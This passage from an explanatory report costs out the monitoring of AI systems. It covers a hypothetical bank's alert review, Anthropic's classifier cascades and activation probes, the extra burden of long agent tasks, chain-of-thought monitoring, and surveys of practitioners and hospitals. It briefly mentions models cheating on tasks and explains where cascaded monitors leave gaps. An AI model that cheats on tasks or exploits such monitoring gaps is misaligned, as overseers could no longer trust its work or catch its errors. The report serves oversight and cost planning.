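The largest item comes from the monitor for serious errors, which raises 10,094 alerts a month because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

**monthly cost = alerts × minutes per alert ÷ 60 × hourly cost = 10,094 × 3 ÷ 60 × $60 ≈ $30,300**

At three minutes per alert, the review takes 505 hours, or the work of three or four full-time employees. Three minutes may be enough to check a fee but not to judge a loan. At five minutes per alert, the review would cost about $50,000.

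The bank could reduce the cost in several ways. The third row assumes that a stricter threshold lowers the monitor's sensitivity from 95% to 70%. The last row assumes that a second monitor also raises a fifth of the first one's false alarms.

| Method | Alerts to read | Hours | Cost | Serious errors found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 10,094 | 505 | $30,300 | 95 |
| Buy a better monitor, with 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity | 1,095 | 55 | $3,300 | 95 |
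| Use a stricter threshold on the same monitor, which also gives 99.9% specificity | 1,070 | 54 | $3,200 | 70 |
| Read a random quarter of the alerts | 2,524 | 126 | $7,600 | 24 |
| Recheck alerts with a second monitor that makes independent mistakes | 190 | 10 | $600 | 90 |
| Recheck alerts with a second monitor that makes similar mistakes | 2,090 | 105 | $6,300 | 90 |

A better monitor is the best option if the bank can find one. The bank could adopt the stricter threshold immediately and cut the cost by nine-tenths, but it would miss 25 serious errors. Finding those 25 by reading every alert costs an extra $27,000, or about $1,100 each. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a serious error costs the customer, and serious errors are by definition the expensive ones.

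The bank pays about $320 for each error it finds, whether it reads all the alerts or a quarter of them. Reading a random quarter would still be enough to notice if serious errors doubled, provided the monitor hadn't changed, but it wouldn't help customers affected by errors in the unread alerts.

None of these methods finds the five errors that the first monitor misses. To estimate an upper limit on the number of missed errors, employees in the earlier example would read 30,000 conversations that the monitor had not flagged. This would take 1,500 hours and cost $90,000, three times as much as a month of alert review. The bank could reasonably do it once a year, or after changing the monitor, but probably not every month.

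### What automated monitors cost to run

Before anyone can review an alert, software has to screen every conversation, and the price depends heavily on the size of the model used. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compares ways of sorting language models' refusals into types. At late-2024 prices, OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $10 per 1,000 classifications, or $10,000 per million, while a small classifier built on a seven-billion-parameter model cost about half a cent per 1,000, or $5 per million.

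The cheap classifier agreed with the majority of human labellers 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than the best large model did, though neither was very good at the task. The classifier is less flexible because it can only sort text into the categories it was trained on. If the bank added a question to its rubric, it could give a large model a new instruction, but it would have to retrain the classifier.

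The most detailed figures from a live service are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the early 2025 version added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The 2026 version adds roughly 1% and refuses 0.05%.

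*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the savings came from. Costs here are relative to running one strong classifier on every exchange, which has a cost of 1.

1. In a cascade, a model about a third as expensive reads everything first and passes about 10% of exchanges to the strong classifier. The cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43.
2. In the newest version, a probe replaces the cheaper model. As Claude writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it would normally discard. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. This costs almost nothing, and about 5.5% of exchanges go on to the strong classifier, so the total is about 0.055.

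The second figure is about an eighth of the first, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. In their example using Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe on a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate small classifier needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a cascade to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that took little compute quickly rejected most of the negative examples. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new computer chip, points out the drawback that the strong classifier checks only what the low-compute one flags.

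The table gives the costs and refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the successive designs.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the earlier generation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One strong classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
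| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in compute overhead seems reliable, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table gives the earlier generation a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The newest design also refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic said in 2025 that the original increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

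The cost of roughly 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, while the refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller, cheaper model. All these figures come from Anthropic.

If each conversation at the bank counted as one request, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 refused conversations a month, compared with 3,800 at 0.38%. Each of those customers might phone the bank instead, and the computing budget wouldn't include the cost of those calls.

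The bank also can't simply copy the cheapest design, a probe, because a probe needs access to the model's activations. The developer or host has that access, but a vendor using an ordinary API does not. A vendor running an open-weight model could build a probe, but the probe might not detect an out-of-date overdraft fee, because the model would be repeating its documents correctly.

Developers can also save time by not holding answers back until they have been checked. According to *Exstill*, smaller classifiers choose what OpenAI's Safety Reasoner examines. The Safety Reasoner, a model that judges content by reasoning about a written policy, sometimes runs separately from the conversation so that users don't have to wait. Such a check can support an investigation or a ban, but it may finish after the user has read the answer.

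### Long tasks and the monitorability tax

Participants in NIST's workshops singled out "lengthy agentic tasks" as a strain on resources. The bank would meet this problem if it let its assistant dispute card payments. A monitor can check an answer about a fee by reading one question and one answer, but it may have to read dozens of steps to check a dispute, because the final message can look fine even when the agent did something wrong earlier. The failures Naveed and colleagues list are repeated loops, unnecessary or invalid requests to other software, half-finished tasks, and correct results reached through unsafe actions.

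If an agent handles a dispute in 60 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads the record once, at the end, processes 30,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole record after every step processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or 915,000 tokens, about 30 times as many. Software can avoid much of this extra work by saving and reusing earlier computations. Waiting until the end still takes less computation, but by then the agent may already have filed a false claim.

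Human review also gets more expensive. If an employee needs half an hour to trace a dispute through the records, reviewing each alert costs $30 instead of $3.

To make an agent easier to check, developers may also have to, for example, release a slightly less capable model or spend more on computing. Baker and colleagues call this a "monitorability tax", a term Rao and colleagues quote.

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor.

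A developer can often achieve similar ability with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI found that the smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Suppose the large model would cost the bank $20,000 a month, while the smaller one would cost $26,000 and resolve 1% fewer disputes. The tax for easier monitoring would be the extra $6,000 a month and the additional unresolved disputes. Monitoring would also cost more because there would be more reasoning to read.

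The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, tested their abilities on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra waiting time. OpenAI also found that monitors generally did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer, so good monitoring makes both the monitor and the model it monitors more expensive to run. A cheaper technique is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and read the reasoning behind its replies. This improved monitoring in early experiments, and a company would use it only in cases that looked suspicious.

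In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost". This is too vague to compare with Anthropic's 1%, but it suggests that monitoring agents is still expensive, even for a company with its own models and large data centres.

### The people who run monitors

The best recent evidence on the workload comes from a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom monitored their systems. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues presented the results in *Understanding Practitioners’ Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* at ICSME, a software maintenance conference, in 2025.

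In the survey, 40% of the answers about difficulties concerned the continuing effort and expense of monitoring. Respondents described learning and modifying tools, paying for labels and storage, and growing tired of false alarms. Another 31% of the answers concerned set-up, such as choosing measures and alert thresholds, and 21% concerned connecting the tools to existing systems. The remaining 8% concerned data, including missing labels.

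Only about 31 participants (34%) answered that question, so the 40% may represent only a dozen people. The researchers found most participants through LinkedIn and other social media, and paid another 28, whom they recruited through a survey company. More than a third of participants lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. The survey is therefore a good source of examples but weak evidence of how common each difficulty is.

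The survey probably also overstates how many organisations monitor, because people who monitor are more likely to answer questions about it. Naveed and colleagues cite Zimelewicz and colleagues' earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use were not monitored.

The low share of complaints about missing labels is surprising, given how much depends on labels. These practitioners may be able to get them easily. Or a team that watches response times and input drift may never have tried to measure how often its system is wrong, and so hasn't noticed that it lacks labels.

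Fixing a fault can also take longer than finding it. About 40% of the participants said identifying and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week. If the bank's assistant misled 270 customers a day about transfer fees, as in the earlier example, about 1,350 more customers would be misled during a five-day repair.

Alert fatigue also reduces the number of errors the bank finds for its money. The calculation assumed that employees recognise every real error they read, but more than 99% of their alerts are false. If boredom makes them overlook a tenth of the real errors, they will find about 86 serious errors instead of 95, at the same cost. The bank can measure how many they miss by adding conversations with known errors to the queue.

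### Unequal capacity in hospitals and government

The evidence on who has the resources to check AI is better for hospitals, because a national survey covers them. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to get worse. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias.

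Hospitals were more likely to have made these checks if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who know how to test one. Most hospitals got their models from the company that supplies their electronic records system. A small independent hospital might reasonably trust that company's tests, but the company may have run them at hospitals with different patients.

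More hospitals seem to be checking now. A US health department brief on the 2024 survey reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive models, and about four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated accuracy. Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and one that tested a model only once, at installation, could answer yes. The figures are therefore better evidence of a gap between rich and poor hospitals than of how many monitor continuously. Testing is also hard for hospitals with money. A review by Andersen and colleagues, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance in health care.

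US federal agencies of every size must monitor the "high-impact" AI they use, meaning systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set this and other minimum practices in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Agencies must also test these systems before use, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

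The memo creates the duty, but it can't appropriate money for staff. Rao and colleagues quote Engler's judgment that "many agencies lack critical capacity regarding algorithmic oversight", which doesn't show how many agencies have enough staff to follow the memo. They also cite Musser and colleagues' warning that organisations may lack the expertise to identify attacks on their AI systems. An agency without that expertise might report few problems because nobody there could recognise them.

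One workshop participant saw the same danger for any organisation without enough AI experts, and predicted "blind spots and overconfidence". In the practitioner survey, about three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems in live use, compared with about half of those who didn't. Perhaps those who don't monitor have such blind spots and miss problems, or perhaps people start to monitor after something goes wrong.

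### Whether comprehensive monitoring is affordable

Comprehensive monitoring clearly costs too much if it means that employees read every conversation. Reading a million conversations would take 50,000 hours and cost $3 million a month. Using software to check every conversation for a list of known problems costs $2,000 in the bank's budget, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can do some of this with about 1% of its computing.

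Rao and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's warning that the computing needed to monitor larger and more complex AI systems "may become prohibitive". Anthropic's results weaken this warning for single exchanges, because the cost of its classifiers fell sharply in about a year. Most of that saving came from better design, not cheaper chips. The warning is more plausible for agents, whose records get longer as they take on longer tasks.

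A 90% cut in computing prices would save the bank only $1,800 a month, or about 3% of its budget. The bank would gain more by spending extra on computing to save staff time. In the more pessimistic example, a second monitor reduced the cost of alert review from $30,300 to $6,300. The bank's total would fall to about $31,000 plus the cost of the second monitor, but it would miss five more serious errors a month.

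The bank can also decide what to check according to risk, as Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend for health care. They start from the tasks that users most need to complete, identify what could go wrong in each, and match the amount of testing to the risk and the resources available. They rely more on automated judges where human review is too slow. At the bank, software could check fee questions while employees read all 2,000 loan conversations each month, which would cost $20,000 at ten minutes per conversation. In the earlier example, 1% of these conversations went wrong, each costing a customer $2,000, so catching every mistake in time would prevent $40,000 in losses.

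The bank might never have listed questions about a dead parent's overdraft as risky, so it should keep checking a random sample of the conversations it considers safe, even though it will usually find nothing.

Organisations can also share the work. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets imaging centres compare how their AI tools perform. When errors are rare, an organisation may be able to monitor for them only by sharing the work. The labels needed to detect a doubling of serious errors would cost a bank working alone about $555,000 per period, but about $5,600 if it pooled its samples with 99 similar banks. The banks would have to use the same assistant, agree on what counts as a serious error, and find a lawful way to share the results.

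Sharing costs would help small banks most. Suppose ten of them, each with 20,000 conversations a month, use the same vendor's assistant and split the costs of set-up, testing new versions, investigation and repair. Each bank's monthly total would fall from about $23,000 to $8,300, or from $1.15 to 41 cents per conversation. If they also divided up the monthly random sample, the cost would fall to about 14 cents per conversation. But each bank would then read only 200 of its own conversations, so if one bank forgot to update its fee schedule, reviewers could easily miss the error.
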